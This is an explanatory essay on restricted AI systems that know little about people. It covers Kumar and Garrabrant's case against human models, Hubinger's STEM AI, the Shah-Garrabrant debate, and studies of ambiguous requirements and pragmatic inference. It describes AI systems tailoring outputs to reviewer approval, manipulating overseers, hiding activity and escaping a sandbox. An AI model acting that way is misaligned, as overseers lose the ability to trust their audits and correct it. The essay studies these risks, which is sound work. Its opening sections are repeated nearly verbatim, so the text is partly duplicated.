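# Natural-language instructions and the human knowledge they bring into restricted AI systems

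## Why some designers want AI that knows little about people, and why instructions are a difficulty

People mostly give instructions to AI systems in ordinary language. A system can work out what the words mean and what the person probably wants because its developers trained it on an enormous body of human writing, which contains a great deal of information about how people think, talk and behave. Some researchers in AI safety, the field that studies how to keep powerful AI systems from doing harm, consider that information a hazard. They would like at least some advanced systems to work in one technical field and know as little as possible about people. But such a system would still need instructions, and it may have trouble understanding them if it knows nothing about the people who give them.

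A human model is any information inside an AI system that lets the system predict what people think, want, approve of or do. It need not be a separate component. For example, a language model contains a human model if it can predict that readers dislike insults. A restricted AI is a system that designers build to solve problems in one domain, such as engineering or mathematics, and that should know little or nothing about people. A Go program that learns only by playing against itself comes close to the pure case. The researchers have in mind a more ambitious system that could design a bridge or a drug on request while knowing almost nothing about the person asking.

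### The case against human models

The fullest statement of the case is *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), by Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant. Both had positions at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a safety research organisation, and Kumar also worked at the AI company DeepMind. Much safety research at the time took the opposite approach. Human values are hard to write down, so researchers were trying to have AI systems learn them from people's stated preferences, actions and approval. Kumar and Garrabrant wanted more people to try building systems without human models, which almost nobody was then doing in a practical way, but they did not ask anyone to stop working on learning values.

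Their main argument is about checking. Suppose engineers have built a very capable AI system and want it to design the mass transit network for a new city. They are fairly confident, but not certain, that it is safe, so they run it in a sandbox (a sealed-off test environment) on invented city data, then on stranger invented data. The designs look reasonable and come with metrics and supporting arguments. Should the engineers run the system on the real city's data and build what it proposes?

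Kumar and Garrabrant argue that if a system contains no human model, a design that looks good is decent evidence of a design that is good. But a system that does contain one may have fitted its output to human approval, which is also the test the engineers are applying. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to a student who studies past exam papers instead of the material. The student's score goes up, but it becomes a less and less reliable measure of what the student knows.

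Suppose, for illustration, that half of a system's candidate designs are good and that human reviewers pass 90% of the good ones. If the system has no information about the reviewers, they might also pass 10% of the bad designs, so a design that passes is good with probability 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.05), or 90%. If a model of the reviewers lets the system raise the pass rate of its bad designs to 80%, that probability falls to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.40), or about 53%, even though the reviewers are as careful as before. Kumar and Garrabrant describe this using mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one thing reduces your uncertainty about another. A model of humans raises the mutual information between the system's outputs and the people auditing them, so the audit is less independent.

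Kumar and Garrabrant acknowledge that removing the human model doesn't entirely remove the problem. When reviewers reject a flawed design, engineers alter the system, and over many rounds they tend to end up with versions whose flaws the reviewers miss. Kumar and Garrabrant argue that this pressure is weaker because it acts only between versions, while a system with a human model can aim at approval every time it searches for an answer. I would add that the argument needs reviewers who can already tell good designs from bad reasonably well.

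## Why some designers want AI that knows little about people, and why instructions are a difficulty

People usually give AI systems instructions in ordinary language, and the system works out what the words mean and what the person probably wants. It can do this because its developers trained it on a large amount of human writing, which contains a great deal of information about how people think, talk and behave. Some researchers in AI safety, the study of how to keep powerful AI systems from doing harm, consider that information a hazard. They would like at least some advanced systems to work in one technical field and know as little as possible about people. But such a system would still need instructions, and it may have trouble understanding them if it knows nothing about people.

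A human model is any information inside an AI system that lets the system predict what people think, want, approve of or do. It need not be a separate component. For example, a language model has a human model if it can predict that readers dislike insults. A restricted AI is a system that designers build to solve problems in one domain, such as engineering or mathematics, and that should know little or nothing about people. A Go program that learns only by playing against itself comes close to fitting this description fully. The researchers have in mind a more ambitious system that could design a bridge or a drug on request while knowing almost nothing about the person who asked.

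### The case against human models

The fullest statement of the case is *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), by Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant. Both had positions at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a safety research organisation, and Kumar also worked at the AI company DeepMind. Much safety research at the time took the opposite approach. Because human values are hard to write down, researchers were trying to have AI systems learn them from what people say they prefer, what they do and what they approve of. Kumar and Garrabrant wanted more people to try building systems without human models, which almost nobody was then doing in a practical way, but they did not ask anyone to stop working on learning values.

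Their main argument is about checking an AI system's work. Suppose engineers want a very capable AI system they have built to design the mass transit network for a new city. They are fairly confident, but not certain, that the system is safe, so they first run it in a sandbox (a sealed-off test environment) on invented city data, then on stranger invented data. The designs look reasonable and come with metrics and supporting arguments. The engineers must then decide whether to run the system on the real city and build what it proposes.

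Kumar and Garrabrant argue that if a system contains no human model, the fact that its design looks good is decent evidence that the design is good. A system with a human model may have fitted its output to human approval, which is also the test the engineers are applying. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to a student who studies past exam papers instead of the material. The student's score goes up, but it becomes a worse measure of what the student knows.

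Suppose half of a system's candidate designs are good, and human reviewers pass 90% of the good ones. If the system has no information about the reviewers, they might also pass 10% of the bad designs, so a design that passes is good with probability 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.05), or 90%. If the system instead has a model of the reviewers that raises the pass rate of its bad designs to 80%, that probability falls to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.40), or about 53%, even though the reviewers are just as careful. Kumar and Garrabrant describe this using mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one thing reduces your uncertainty about another. A human model raises the mutual information between the system's outputs and its auditors' judgement, which makes the audit less independent.

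Kumar and Garrabrant acknowledge that removing the human model doesn't remove the problem entirely. When reviewers reject a flawed design, engineers alter the system, and over many rounds they tend to end up with versions whose flaws the reviewers miss. Kumar and Garrabrant reply that this pressure is weaker because it acts only between versions, while a system with a human model can aim at approval every time it searches for an answer. The argument also depends on reviewers who can already tell good from bad reasonably well, since an independent audit by people who don't understand transit would still be a poor one.

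They also worry about software errors. A team might have a correct theory of safe AI but implement it badly, so designs close to the intended one matter too. Their toy example is a bug that makes the system minimise what it should maximise. A system meant to solve puzzles would then try to leave them unsolved, but the result would be much worse if the objective was something like human satisfaction. According to the summary in the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of safety research, a badly broken system without human models might still pursue some unrelated goal, treat people as obstacles and cause extinction, while one with human models might optimise for human suffering. The claimed benefit of leaving out human models is therefore that the worst outcomes would be less bad.

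Manipulation is the more intuitive concern. A system with a good psychological model of its overseers could predict what mistakes they will make, what loopholes they will overlook and how they will react to what it does. It would need such predictions to hide its activity or talk someone into giving it access. Kumar and Garrabrant add a few other risks, some quite speculative. Outsiders could extort a system that cares about what people value by threatening those things, and a sufficiently detailed simulation of a person might be able to suffer. Kumar and Garrabrant also think that predicting humans, who pursue goals, might produce goal-pursuing parts inside the system, but that this adds only a little risk.

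### An AI that only does science and engineering

In *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, Evan Hubinger (2020) made the general advice more specific in a proposal called STEM AI. Developers would train a model purely on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, while using transparency tools (methods for inspecting a network's internal computations) to check that it isn't modelling anything beyond those problems. Without complex models of human behaviour, the system should be far less able to deceive people.

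Hubinger thought that the best possible STEM AI, in the limit of training, would probably have goals that put it at odds with people, so safety would depend on stopping such goals from arising in practice. The sandbox isn't quite enough for that, because a model that considers only things inside the sandbox could still build other models that consider things outside it.

Hubinger also called usefulness one of the biggest sticking points. A system that can only solve technical problems can't do most of what people want from advanced AI, though he thought solving problems like protein folding or nanotechnology might be valuable enough to make up for this. But STEM AI is a bad choice for a first advanced AI that is meant to help make the second one safe, because its safety comes from not thinking about humans at all, including how to align AI systems with them. Hubinger worried that the technology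 it produced could make advanced AI much easier to build without making it any more likely to be safe.

He does not include the difficulty of telling a STEM AI what to do among its drawbacks. *Behaviorist genie*, an entry in Arbital's online collection of alignment ideas, does discuss this difficulty for a similar system, one barred from modelling minds in more detail than some approved class of simple models. The entry rates this as one of the few restrictions that might make an AI safer and still leave it powerful enough to matter. It also acknowledges that the restriction would block obvious ways of conveying goals, even for limited commands.

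One commenter under the entry doubted that any of this would help much. The commenter found it hard to imagine that engineers could more or less control an AI and run into trouble only once it started thinking about people. Such a bug, the commenter argued, would indicate something deeply wrong that would probably cause harm one way or another. This seems a fair reply to the argument from software errors. It is weaker against the argument from audits, which applies even when the software does exactly what its engineers intended.

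### Somebody has to say what the task is

A task specification defines which outcomes count as doing the task, and can be a sentence, a formula or a set of examples. When people write a specification explicitly, say as a quantity to maximise, they usually leave out things they care about. Researchers have responded by making specifications more indirect and leaving the machine to figure out more of what the person wants. Kumar and Garrabrant admit that specification is a problem for their approach, and found it "currently hard to see" how to automate the step from a vaguely stated task to a correct specification without modelling humans.

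Schneier and Raghavan (2026) give an everyday example in *Why AI Needs a “Genie Coefficient”*. If you ask a friend to get you coffee, the friend pours a cup or buys one. The friend doesn't bring you a bag of raw beans or snatch a cup from a stranger, even though you never ruled those out. In their view, nobody could list all the exceptions in advance, and communication works because a reasonable listener can guess them from shared context. A restricted AI is designed to have very little of that context.

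Another entry, Arbital's *Do-What-I-Mean hierarchy*, describes what it would be like to work with such a listener. It illustrates several levels of understanding with the instruction to cure a patient's cancer.

- With no grasp of human intentions, the system may propose plans that remove the cancer and kill the patient, and the user has to find and veto them.
- With a general notion of human health, and of the fact that people care about it, the system needs fewer rounds of questions before it has an acceptable plan.
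- Further up, it has read a great quantity of online writing, built a model of human psychology from it, and can guess that the user wants the patient healthy for the patient's own sake.

Each level saves the user work by putting more knowledge of people into the machine. The risks in the entry include that the machine could deceive its programmers more easily, and that users may stop checking a system that guesses right 99% of the time when the stakes require far greater reliability.

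Kumar and Garrabrant see only two ways to get useful work from a system without human models. Either people specify the task precisely without referring to human wishes, or another system that also lacks a human model helps them do so. This looks manageable for theorem proving, because the statement of the theorem is the specification. It looks much harder for the transit network, because the network exists to serve passengers.

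### Garrabrant and Shah

Rohin Shah, another safety researcher, thought this difficulty made the plan unworkable. He argued in the Alignment Newsletter that people want very specific behaviour from AI systems, so a system needs a lot of information from them. If it understands that information, it has a model of humans, perhaps an implicit one. Without such a model, the system won't be very useful, and people will use something else.

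He also made the argument roughly quantitative. Each bit of information about what people want halves the set of behaviours the system could have, so *k* bits shrink the set by a factor of 2^*k*, and picking one behaviour from a million takes about 20 bits. A general rule such as "other things equal, prefer plans with little impact" supplies only a few bits. The most useful systems would be those that get the most bits and interpret them correctly.

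It's less clear that all of these bits are knowledge about people. A table of the loads a bridge must bear rules out nearly every arrangement of steel, but a reader would learn little about anyone's psychology from it. Shah's argument looks strongest where the acceptable result depends on taste, habit or social convention, and weaker where somebody can state the requirements in physical units.

Shah, by then at DeepMind, and Garrabrant returned to the question in a moderated conversation in February 2021. Shah began by arguing that human modelling is a matter of degree, which he put on a scale from 0 to 10, and that a system's place on that scale depends mainly on its task. Selling things requires knowledge of people, for example, while physics mostly doesn't. He thought the source of the training feedback mattered much less. Their test case was iterated distillation and amplification (IDA),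 in which a person answers hard questions with a model's help, developers train the model to imitate the assisted person, and the cycle repeats. People are involved throughout this process, but Shah expected that it could still produce a very capable physics system that doesn't know much about humans.

Garrabrant answered that the humans in IDA oversee the system as well as solve physics problems. Shah then restated the point in terms both could accept. Feedback on results can be fairly independent of people, because an answer in physics is right or wrong whoever looks at it. Feedback on the process that produced the answer carries a lot of information about the people giving it, because nobody seems to have a clean, human-free account of good reasoning. Shah guessed that process feedback might multiply the human information in a physics system by ten, a number he made up on the spot, and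 add perhaps 1% in a sales system. He said afterwards that he hadn't appreciated this when the conversation began. The source of the feedback therefore matters most for the technical tasks that restricted AI is meant for.

Without oversight of the process, the system has to discover how to reason by something like evolution, and it may end up reasoning in ways its developers don't understand. Garrabrant acknowledged this as a real risk of his preferred path. His case for the path had also changed since 2019. He thought that with perhaps 20 years of work, researchers might learn to tell a system that is thinking about physics from one that is thinking about people. Once a system is allowed to think about people, they would have to tell honest help from manipulation, and he saw no hope of that. Shah agreed that this would be harder, but he was much more optimistic about oversight in general.

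Shah also expected learning to reason from humans to win out in most cases, because it is so much easier than learning from scratch. He granted that AlphaFold, DeepMind's protein-structure system, shows that the human-free approach sometimes works. But he thought systems without human models would probably be uncompetitive, so avoiding human models would help mainly if one developer had a commanding lead or the world had coordinated very strongly. He also thought the safety benefit might not last, because a STEM system far beyond human ability, if it had goals, could seek more resources, start learning about the outside world and very quickly find out what it needed to know about people.

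Garrabrant did not dispute the last point and said he wouldn't want to rely on such systems forever. He put a "small but non-negligible" probability on their being enough to get humanity through the dangerous period. He argued for studying them because the two paths carry different kinds of risk and he wasn't satisfied with either. Shah thought the IDA path was many orders of magnitude more likely to work, but still favoured steering AI towards physics and engineering and away from sales and marketing.

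Garrabrant suggested that IDA, properly done, should work almost as well if well-intentioned aliens replaced all the humans in it. Language came up only in the questions afterwards, when Donald Hobson objected that the aliens wouldn't understand English. Garrabrant replied that the humans are there to help solve physics problems safely, and that human values don't need to enter through them. This is a good answer if the problem is already stated as physics, but if it is stated in English, something in the system has to know English.

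### Three routes

Human knowledge can enter a restricted AI through its training data, through the individual request, and through the vocabulary in which people state tasks.

AI systems most obviously acquire knowledge of people through their training data. A model that has processed a million office emails can predict that people soften bad news for their bosses, even if its owner only ever asks it about valves. Developers can filter the data, but the leading systems of 2026 still learn from vast amounts of human text. Kumar and Garrabrant had suggested promoting research on AI that develops in computer-generated virtual environments, which seemed to them much less likely to produce models of humans than training on human text and video, but the field mostly did not follow this suggestion. *Superintelligent agents pose catastrophic risks* includes a milder version of the idea, listing the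 restriction of an AI's knowledge to one domain of expertise as one option among several for reducing risk. Another option on the list is a trustworthy AI that guards against dangerous actions by other systems. Its developers would train it to explain human behaviour scientifically, which requires a rather good model of humans.

Information about people can also enter the system through a request. Suppose an engineer types, "My director hates delays, so give me a pump design she'll sign off by Friday." The system now has information about the director that careful selection of training data could not have kept out. How much the system can do with that information depends on what it learned before.

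Vocabulary is the least visible of the three. A command language for laying out buildings might let users ask for a "comfortable" room. Whoever defined that word had to specify temperatures and ceiling heights that suit human bodies, so the system contains that information before anyone types a command. (Kumar and Garrabrant noticed more generally that even abstract puzzles carry traces of the motives of the people who set them.) Restricting users to a fixed list of commands would keep out the engineer's remark about her director, but the definition of "comfortable" would remain in the system.

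Some of these examples are much more worrying than others. A table of comfortable temperatures is information about people, but it would be nearly useless for deceiving them. Information about what a particular reviewer tends to overlook could help a system deceive that reviewer. Mutual information doesn't capture this difference because it includes any statistical connection with people. Garrabrant said in the conversation with Shah that he did not mean it as the measure of whether a system models humans, and he thought the right concept might not exist yet.

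Kumar and Garrabrant end their 2019 post by advising that human modelling be done very well where it is a good idea and not at all where it is a bad one, so designers should probably make this yes-or-no choice early. This advice is hard to apply to a system that takes instructions from people, because such a system will have some information about them. How much it has depends a good deal on how much the instructions leave it to work out.

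## What an ordinary request leaves unsaid

Software engineers have studied incomplete instructions for decades, because a client usually describes a new system in a written requirements specification and other people then build it. Most clients write the specification in everyday language. *From Contract Drafting to Software Specification* (Berry, Kamsties and Krieger, 2003) cites a University of Trento survey in which 71.8% of the documents available for analysis were in common natural language and only 5.3% were in a formalised language.

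These documents are long free-form requests, which are instructions written in whatever everyday words the writer chooses. They make good evidence because researchers can compare what the client wrote with what the builders made. But the builders are people, so they bring knowledge to the document that a restricted AI would lack.

### Ambiguity, vagueness and omission

A word is lexically ambiguous when it has several meanings. For example, "bank" can mean the side of a river or a business that looks after money. A sentence is syntactically ambiguous when its words fit more than one grammatical structure. In "The police shot the rioters with guns", an example in the handbook by Berry and colleagues, either the police or the rioters may have had the guns.

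Small words can cause serious versions of this problem. Another of their examples is a requirement to issue an alert for aircraft that are non-friendly and have an unknown mission or could enter restricted airspace within five minutes. If "and" is applied first, a friendly aircraft that could enter the airspace within five minutes sets off the alert. If "or" is applied first, only non-friendly aircraft can do so. Some controlled languages have rules that settle such cases in advance.

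Referential ambiguity occurs when a word such as "they" could refer to more than one thing. In "The trucks shall treat the roads before they freeze", "they" could be the trucks or the roads. Berry and colleagues treat this as a kind of pragmatic ambiguity, in which a sentence has several meanings in the context where someone uses it. That context includes the surrounding sentences, the situation, and what the writer and reader already know. For example, in "Every student thinks she is a genius", "she" could be each student herself or one woman the speaker has just mentioned.

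A vague word has borderline cases. Someone 1.8 metres in height is neither clearly tall nor clearly not tall, and a more precise measurement will not settle it. In a specification, "fast response time" is vague because nobody can say exactly how fast the system must be to meet it. The client could replace the phrase with a number, but might still wonder whether the number captured what mattered.

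Sometimes the writer of a request simply leaves something out. Berry and colleagues borrow an example that asks for a means of protecting a small group of people from the hostile elements of their environment. An igloo, a Bavarian castle and a space station would all satisfy this request, because it doesn't specify cost, size or material, or describe the environment.

A request is underspecified when it leaves out something that affects whether the result is acceptable. Some omissions don't matter. For example, "Sue is visiting her cousin" doesn't say whether the cousin is male or female, and usually nobody needs to know. To tell which omissions matter, a reader needs some idea of what the request is for.

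### Gaps that readers don't notice

Readers often take the first meaning that comes to mind and never realise there was another, so they don't ask which one the writer intended. Berry and colleagues call this unconscious disambiguation.

In one example, a requirement was to shut off some pumps if the water level in a tank remained above 100 metres for more than four seconds. The "water level" could be the mean over the four seconds, the median, the minimum or the root mean square (the square root of the average squared level). The engineers assumed the minimum without saying so. Suppose waves make the level swing between 98 and 106 metres every second, with an average of 102. A shut-off based on the mean would trigger, but one based on the minimum never would, because the level keeps dipping below 100.

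Berry and colleagues admit that they had also assumed the minimum and had seen no ambiguity. The text hadn't mentioned waves, and in still water all four readings give the same result. The engineers needed to know about the water in the tank, so knowing more about people would not have helped much.

Many ambiguities do no harm because everybody reads the sentence the same way. Researchers call an ambiguity nocuous if different readers interpret the text differently, so whether it is nocuous depends on the readers as well as the text. Chantree, Nuseibeh, de Roeck and Willis (2006) worked on identifying nocuous ambiguities. *Analysing Anaphoric Ambiguity in Natural Language Requirements* (Yang, de Roeck and colleagues, 2011) extended the work to pronouns and similar expressions with an automated method.

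The direct way to measure this is to ask several people what a sentence means and compare their answers. One test in the requirements literature uses ten people and treats a sentence as probably ambiguous if they give more than one interpretation. Berry and colleagues object that even if all ten agree, an eleventh person might not. The ten could also agree and all be wrong, as the pump engineers were.

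### One request, sorted by what it would take to fill the gaps

Suppose an engineer asks a restricted AI to "design a light bracket that holds the pump and is easy to remove." A human colleague could probably start sketching straight away. The table lists some of what the colleague would have to fill in, sorted by the kind of knowledge needed.

| Knowledge needed | What the request leaves open |
| --- | --- |
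| Language | Whether "light" means low in mass, pale in colour or intended for a lamp; whether the bracket or the pump should be easy to remove |
| Engineering | The pump's mass, vibration and temperature; what the bracket attaches to; the material; the margin of strength |
| The person asking | Which pump; what saving 100 grams is worth; how often someone will remove the bracket; whether to deliver a sketch or a manufacturing file |
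| Human bodies and customs | How much force a hand can apply; whether fingers or a spanner will fit; whether the user wears gloves; which way people expect a screw to turn |

A system without human models could work out most of the missing engineering details. With the pump's data sheet and a drawing of the wall, it could calculate the loads, choose a material and check that the bracket won't resonate at the pump's running speed, all without predicting what anyone thinks.

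The language gaps are partly manageable too. A system that only designs mechanical parts can treat "light" as low in mass because it has no use for the other meanings. The grammar also helps, because "is easy to remove" describes the bracket. But people often remove a bracket to get at the pump, so the engineer may want the pump to come out quickly. A system that relied on grammar alone could design a bracket that unclips quickly from the wall but stays bolted to the pump.

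Knowing about people in general doesn't reveal which pump the engineer means or how much money is available. A human designer who had never met the engineer would have to ask as well. This information has to come from the request, an attached document or an answer to a question.

Plain data can fill only some of the gaps about bodies and customs. A parts catalogue shows that most screws tighten clockwise, and a table can list how much force hands can apply. A restricted AI could use both, much as it could use a table of comfortable room temperatures. It would be harder for the AI to realise that "easy to remove" calls for the table of hand forces, and then to decide how easy is easy enough. Suppose one bracket weighs 400 grams and has eight small screws, while another weighs 600 grams and has two wing bolts. The AI can't tell from mechanics alone which is better, because that depends on how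 often someone will remove the bracket and how much they mind the extra work.

### Ambiguity causes fewer failures than expected

Despite so many gaps, misread instructions did much less damage in real projects than requirements researchers had long suspected, according to later studies. Don Gause's list of the five most important sources of requirements failure, quoted by Berry and colleagues, includes too much unrecognised disambiguation.

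*Ambiguity in Natural Language Software Requirements* (de Bruijn and Dekkers, 2010) examines a failed data-processing project. The project took over 40,000 hours against an estimate of 10,000, and was cancelled in May 2009 after independent testers found more than 100 blocking issues. The contractor believed that ambiguous requirements had caused many of these issues, and the study set out to check this.

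To see how ambiguous the document was, de Bruijn and Dekkers sampled 102 of its 279 requirements. Three experienced professionals who knew nothing about the project wrote down what they thought each one meant, then compared their readings. All three agreed on 36 requirements, but they had two readings of 41 and three of the other 25. In a separate review using the handbook's categories, two people judged 82 requirements ambiguous. Vagueness was by far the most common problem, appearing in 58 requirements.

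They also ran the requirements through a program that lists every grammatical structure a sentence could have. It found more than one structure for 94 of them. The average was 33 per requirement, even though the program stopped counting at 50. People don't notice most of these structures. The three professionals also agreed on 27 requirements that the reviewers had marked as ambiguous.

Some of this agreement may have been superficial. One requirement asked for an overview of old and new values with difference percentages, and all three professionals took this to mean the difference between the two values. But de Bruijn and Dekkers point out that the requirement doesn't specify which value to divide by. A rise from 80 to 100 is 25% of the old value and 20% of the new one.

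They then examined 40 of the 109 most serious issues, including five that they had picked out because ambiguity seemed a likely cause. They blamed ambiguity only if an issue met all of these conditions:

- The software satisfied the requirement on a valid reading.
- The testers rejected it because of a different valid reading.
- The testers weren't objecting to a design choice that the requirement had left to the contractor.
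- Clearer wording would have prevented the disagreement.

Only one issue met all four. The requirement asked for batch processing to finish "within a reasonable time frame", and the testers thought it took too long. Making it faster took about 550 hours, or roughly 2% of the budget overrun.

Other projects have shown similar results. Philippo, Heijstek and colleagues (2013), in *Requirement Ambiguity Not as Important as Expected*, collected data on 40 industrial projects and found no correlation between requirement ambiguity and project success. Berry, whose handbook had called unintended ambiguity the Achilles' heel of specifications, co-wrote the paper. According to Ribeiro (2016), in *The Prevalence and Impact of Persistent Ambiguity in Software Requirements Specification Documents*, Philippo also examined 100 defects in a successful project with 205 requirements. Ambiguity had caused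 three of them, all cheap to repair.

But these studies mostly count disagreements about what the words mean, and many of the failed project's issues involved things the document left out. De Bruijn and Dekkers found no relevant requirement for five of their 40 issues. They attributed another 27 to incorrect implementation because the contractor had accepted the blame. When they looked more closely at 13 of those 27, nine had no matching requirement either. The contractor had thought the testers' complaints were reasonable and called them bugs.

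At least 14 of the 40 issues concerned something that nobody had written down. If nine in 13 is typical of all 27, the total is about 24. Underspecification seems to have caused a lot of the project's trouble, though ambiguous wording may not have ruined it. This matters for restricted AI because most of the gaps in the bracket request are also omissions.

### Do people repair the gaps from shared context?

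There were few misreadings, probably because people use what they have in common to make sense of unclear instructions. The developers on the failed project knew from the start that the requirements were unclear, so they tried to clarify them in workshops with the customer, for which the budget allowed 180 hours. De Bruijn and Dekkers speculate that a document that looks clear could be more dangerous, because the developers would ask fewer questions.

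But conversation can't be the whole explanation. The testers worked from the original document and had no contact with the developers, yet the two groups rarely disagreed about what a requirement meant. A shared profession doesn't seem to be enough either. The three outside professionals had domain knowledge similar to the developers' but still disagreed about almost two-thirds of the requirements.

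This suggests that knowing the particular project helps a great deal. But some of the outsiders' disagreements might not have mattered in practice. For instance, they were convinced that they read a requirement about changing a process's start and end dates differently, yet de Bruijn and Dekkers found it hard to believe that the outsiders would have built different things.

Ribeiro also objected that De Bruijn and Philippo had both examined random samples, which could easily miss a rare but very expensive misreading. Ribeiro therefore searched three projects' specifications for "persistent ambiguities", which people are generally unaware of and so wouldn't raise in a meeting. An example from the handbook is "Every light has their switch", where the lights might share one switch or have one each.

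*The prevalence and severity of persistent ambiguity in software requirements specifications* (Ribeiro and Berry, 2020) reports that persistent ambiguities turned up once every 15 pages on average, ranging from once every 3 pages in one project to once every 56 in another. Ribeiro then asked each project's chief requirements engineer about the ambiguities likely to have the greatest impact. None had caused expensive damage, apparently because the engineers had all unconsciously resolved them in the same way. Ribeiro and Berry concluded that a serious requirements process is enough to bring everyone to the same reading, whether or not they are aware of it.

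This fits the idea that shared context fills the gaps, but the test wasn't very demanding, because one senior engineer per project supplied the evidence about damage and the study had no comparison group of builders who lacked the context. Other evidence suggests that people in the conversation still miss things. In *Interview Review*, a preliminary study of customer interviews, Ferrari and Gnesi (2017) found that reviewers detected ambiguities that the analysts had missed in 46% of cases.

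The best available comparison is still between the insiders and outsiders in the study by de Bruijn and Dekkers. The insiders seldom had trouble over the meaning of a requirement, while outsiders who read the document without any background often disagreed. If context explains the difference, the reassuring results are weak evidence of how a restricted AI would do. It would be more like an outsider, and it would also lack most of what the outsiders knew about customers, offices and what people find reasonable.

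### Language models and clarifying questions

Language models have learned much of this background from human text, but they don't fill gaps reliably. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) studied prompts, the instructions developers give a model when they build an application on it, and found that models could infer unspecified requirements 41.1% of the time. This figure dates from May 2025, so it may well be too low for the strongest models of late 2026.

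The same researchers found that underspecified prompts were twice as likely to start performing worse when a developer changed the prompt or switched to another model, and accuracy sometimes fell by more than 20%. For the bracket, a model might give dimensions in millimetres by default and switch to inches after an update. A user who had never asked for millimetres would have been relying on the old model's default without knowing it. Better models will presumably guess right more often, but users will still find it hard to tell which guesses they are relying on.

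Yang and colleagues found that writing every requirement into the prompt didn't consistently help, because models have a limited ability to follow instructions and the requirements can conflict. Standard tools for automatically improving prompts brought little benefit. A method designed to take the requirements into account did better, but it improved on the baselines by only 4.8% on average.

Writing everything down is hard work for people too. De Bruijn and Dekkers rewrote five ambiguous requirements using the handbook's rules, which took about half a day, not counting any check that the new wording matched what the customer wanted. The average length rose from 25 words to 46. Reviewers then agreed on four of the five. The fifth still contained a vague word, and removing it would have meant requiring a specific solution and ruling out designs the customer would have accepted. The bracket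 request has the same problem. "Fix it with two wing bolts" is much clearer than "easy to remove", but it excludes a clip that the engineer might have preferred.

A system could also ask the user for clarification. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation (2025)* reviews earlier work on how conversational models respond to underspecified queries, including by hedging, refusing and asking clarifying questions. It also describes a system by Sarkar and colleagues that improved responses by rewriting the user's instructions to account for what was missing. Berry and colleagues recommend a similar practice between people, in which the reader tells the writer how they have understood a requirement so that the writer can easily point out mistakes. They think this is one of the most effective ways to find ambiguities, although it takes more effort than most.

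A restricted AI could do some of this. It could show the engineer a drawing and ask for the pump's mass, which it needs to calculate the loads. But it can do the calculation without knowing about gloves. To ask about them, it needs some reason to think that someone wearing gloves might have to undo the screws. Its designers could put the question on a fixed list, but then somebody who understands how people use brackets has to think of it in advance.

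## Following the words or inferring the intention

People can leave a lot out of their requests because they expect the listener to work out the rest. Pragmatic inference is working out what a speaker means from what they said, what they could have said instead, and the situation. A system could instead use literal execution, which means acting on the conventional meaning of the words without this inference. Literal execution looks attractive for a restricted AI because it seems to need very little knowledge of people, but it gives up the inference that human listeners rely on all the time.

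### Grice's account of implied meaning

The philosopher Paul Grice gave the best-known account of pragmatic inference in 1975. He used the word "implicature" for something a speaker suggests without literally saying it. In one of his examples, a motorist says he is out of petrol, and a passer-by answers that there is a garage round the corner. The passer-by hasn't said the garage is open, but the answer would be no help if it were closed, so the motorist assumes it's open.

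Grice thought this works because people talking to each other normally try to contribute what the conversation's purpose requires, and expect the same of each other. He called this the cooperative principle and spelled it out in four maxims. Speakers should give enough information but not too much, be truthful, be relevant and be clear. A listener who assumes the speaker is following these maxims can ask what would have to be true for the remark to make sense.

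The answer is still a guess, because the passer-by could add "but it shuts at six" without contradicting himself, and the motorist would then drop the assumption.

An engineer who asks for a "light" bracket without giving a figure probably has no strict weight limit, because engineers who have one usually mention it. To infer this, a system needs to know what engineers tend to say, which it can't learn from a dictionary or a book on mechanics.

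### The rational speech acts model

In *Predicting Pragmatic Reasoning in Language Games*, Frank and Goodman (2012) turned this kind of reasoning into a calculation, now known as the rational speech acts model. Suppose a speaker and a listener can both see a blue square, a blue circle and a green square. The speaker must pick out one of these shapes with a single word: "blue", "green", "square" or "circle".

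*A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework* (2021) sets out the model's three layers in general form. In the formulas below, *r* is an object, *w* is a word, and ∝ means "proportional to", so the probabilities still have to be scaled to add up to 1.

- The literal listener knows only what the words mean. If a word fits *n* objects, each of them gets probability L₀(*r* | *w*) = 1/*n*, and the other objects get 0.
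- The speaker chooses a word that would help the literal listener find the right object: S(*w* | *r*) ∝ exp(α × [log L₀(*r* | *w*) − cost(*w*)]).
- The pragmatic listener hears the word and reasons backwards to the object: L₁(*r* | *w*) ∝ S(*w* | *r*) × P(*r*).

The prior P(*r*) is how likely the speaker was to mean that object before saying anything. The cost covers whatever makes a word inconvenient to use, such as its length. When the speaker's rationality parameter α is close to 0, the speaker picks almost at random among the words that fit, and when it's large, the speaker nearly always picks the most informative word.

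If α is 1 and no word carries a penalty, the speaker chooses each word that fits with probability proportional to 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of objects the word fits. A word that fits one object is therefore twice as likely as a word that fits two. This gives the following probabilities.

| Object the speaker means | "blue" | "green" | "square" | "circle" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Blue square | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
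| Blue circle | 1/3 | 0 | 0 | 2/3 |
| Green square | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |

Suppose the speaker says "blue". For the literal listener, the blue square and the blue circle are equally likely. The pragmatic listener compares the two entries in the "blue" column. With equal priors, the probability of the blue square is (1/2) / (1/2 + 1/3), or 60%, and the probability of the blue circle is 40%. The square is more likely because a speaker who meant the circle had a better word available and would probably have used it.

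Frank and Goodman tested the model by asking people to bet. One group bet on which word a speaker would use for a given object, and another bet on which object a speaker meant by a given word. The average bets correlated with the model's predictions at 0.98 for the choice of word and 0.99 for the choice of object. Some predictions were easy, since "green" can only mean the green square. When Frank and Goodman left out the predictions of 0 and 100, the correlation for the choice of object was still 0.87.

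### What the listener has to know about the speaker

The pragmatic listener in this model needs three facts about people that the literal listener doesn't: the prior, the cost of each word and the rationality parameter. A small change to any of these changes the pragmatic listener's answer.

Suppose people are twice as likely to talk about the circle as about either square. The pragmatic listener who hears "blue" then puts 57% on the blue circle, so its best guess switches to the circle. Frank and Goodman had no way to calculate such a prior in advance, so this part of their model relied on people's judgments from the start. They told a third group that the speaker had used a word the participants didn't know, and asked them to bet on which object the speaker meant.

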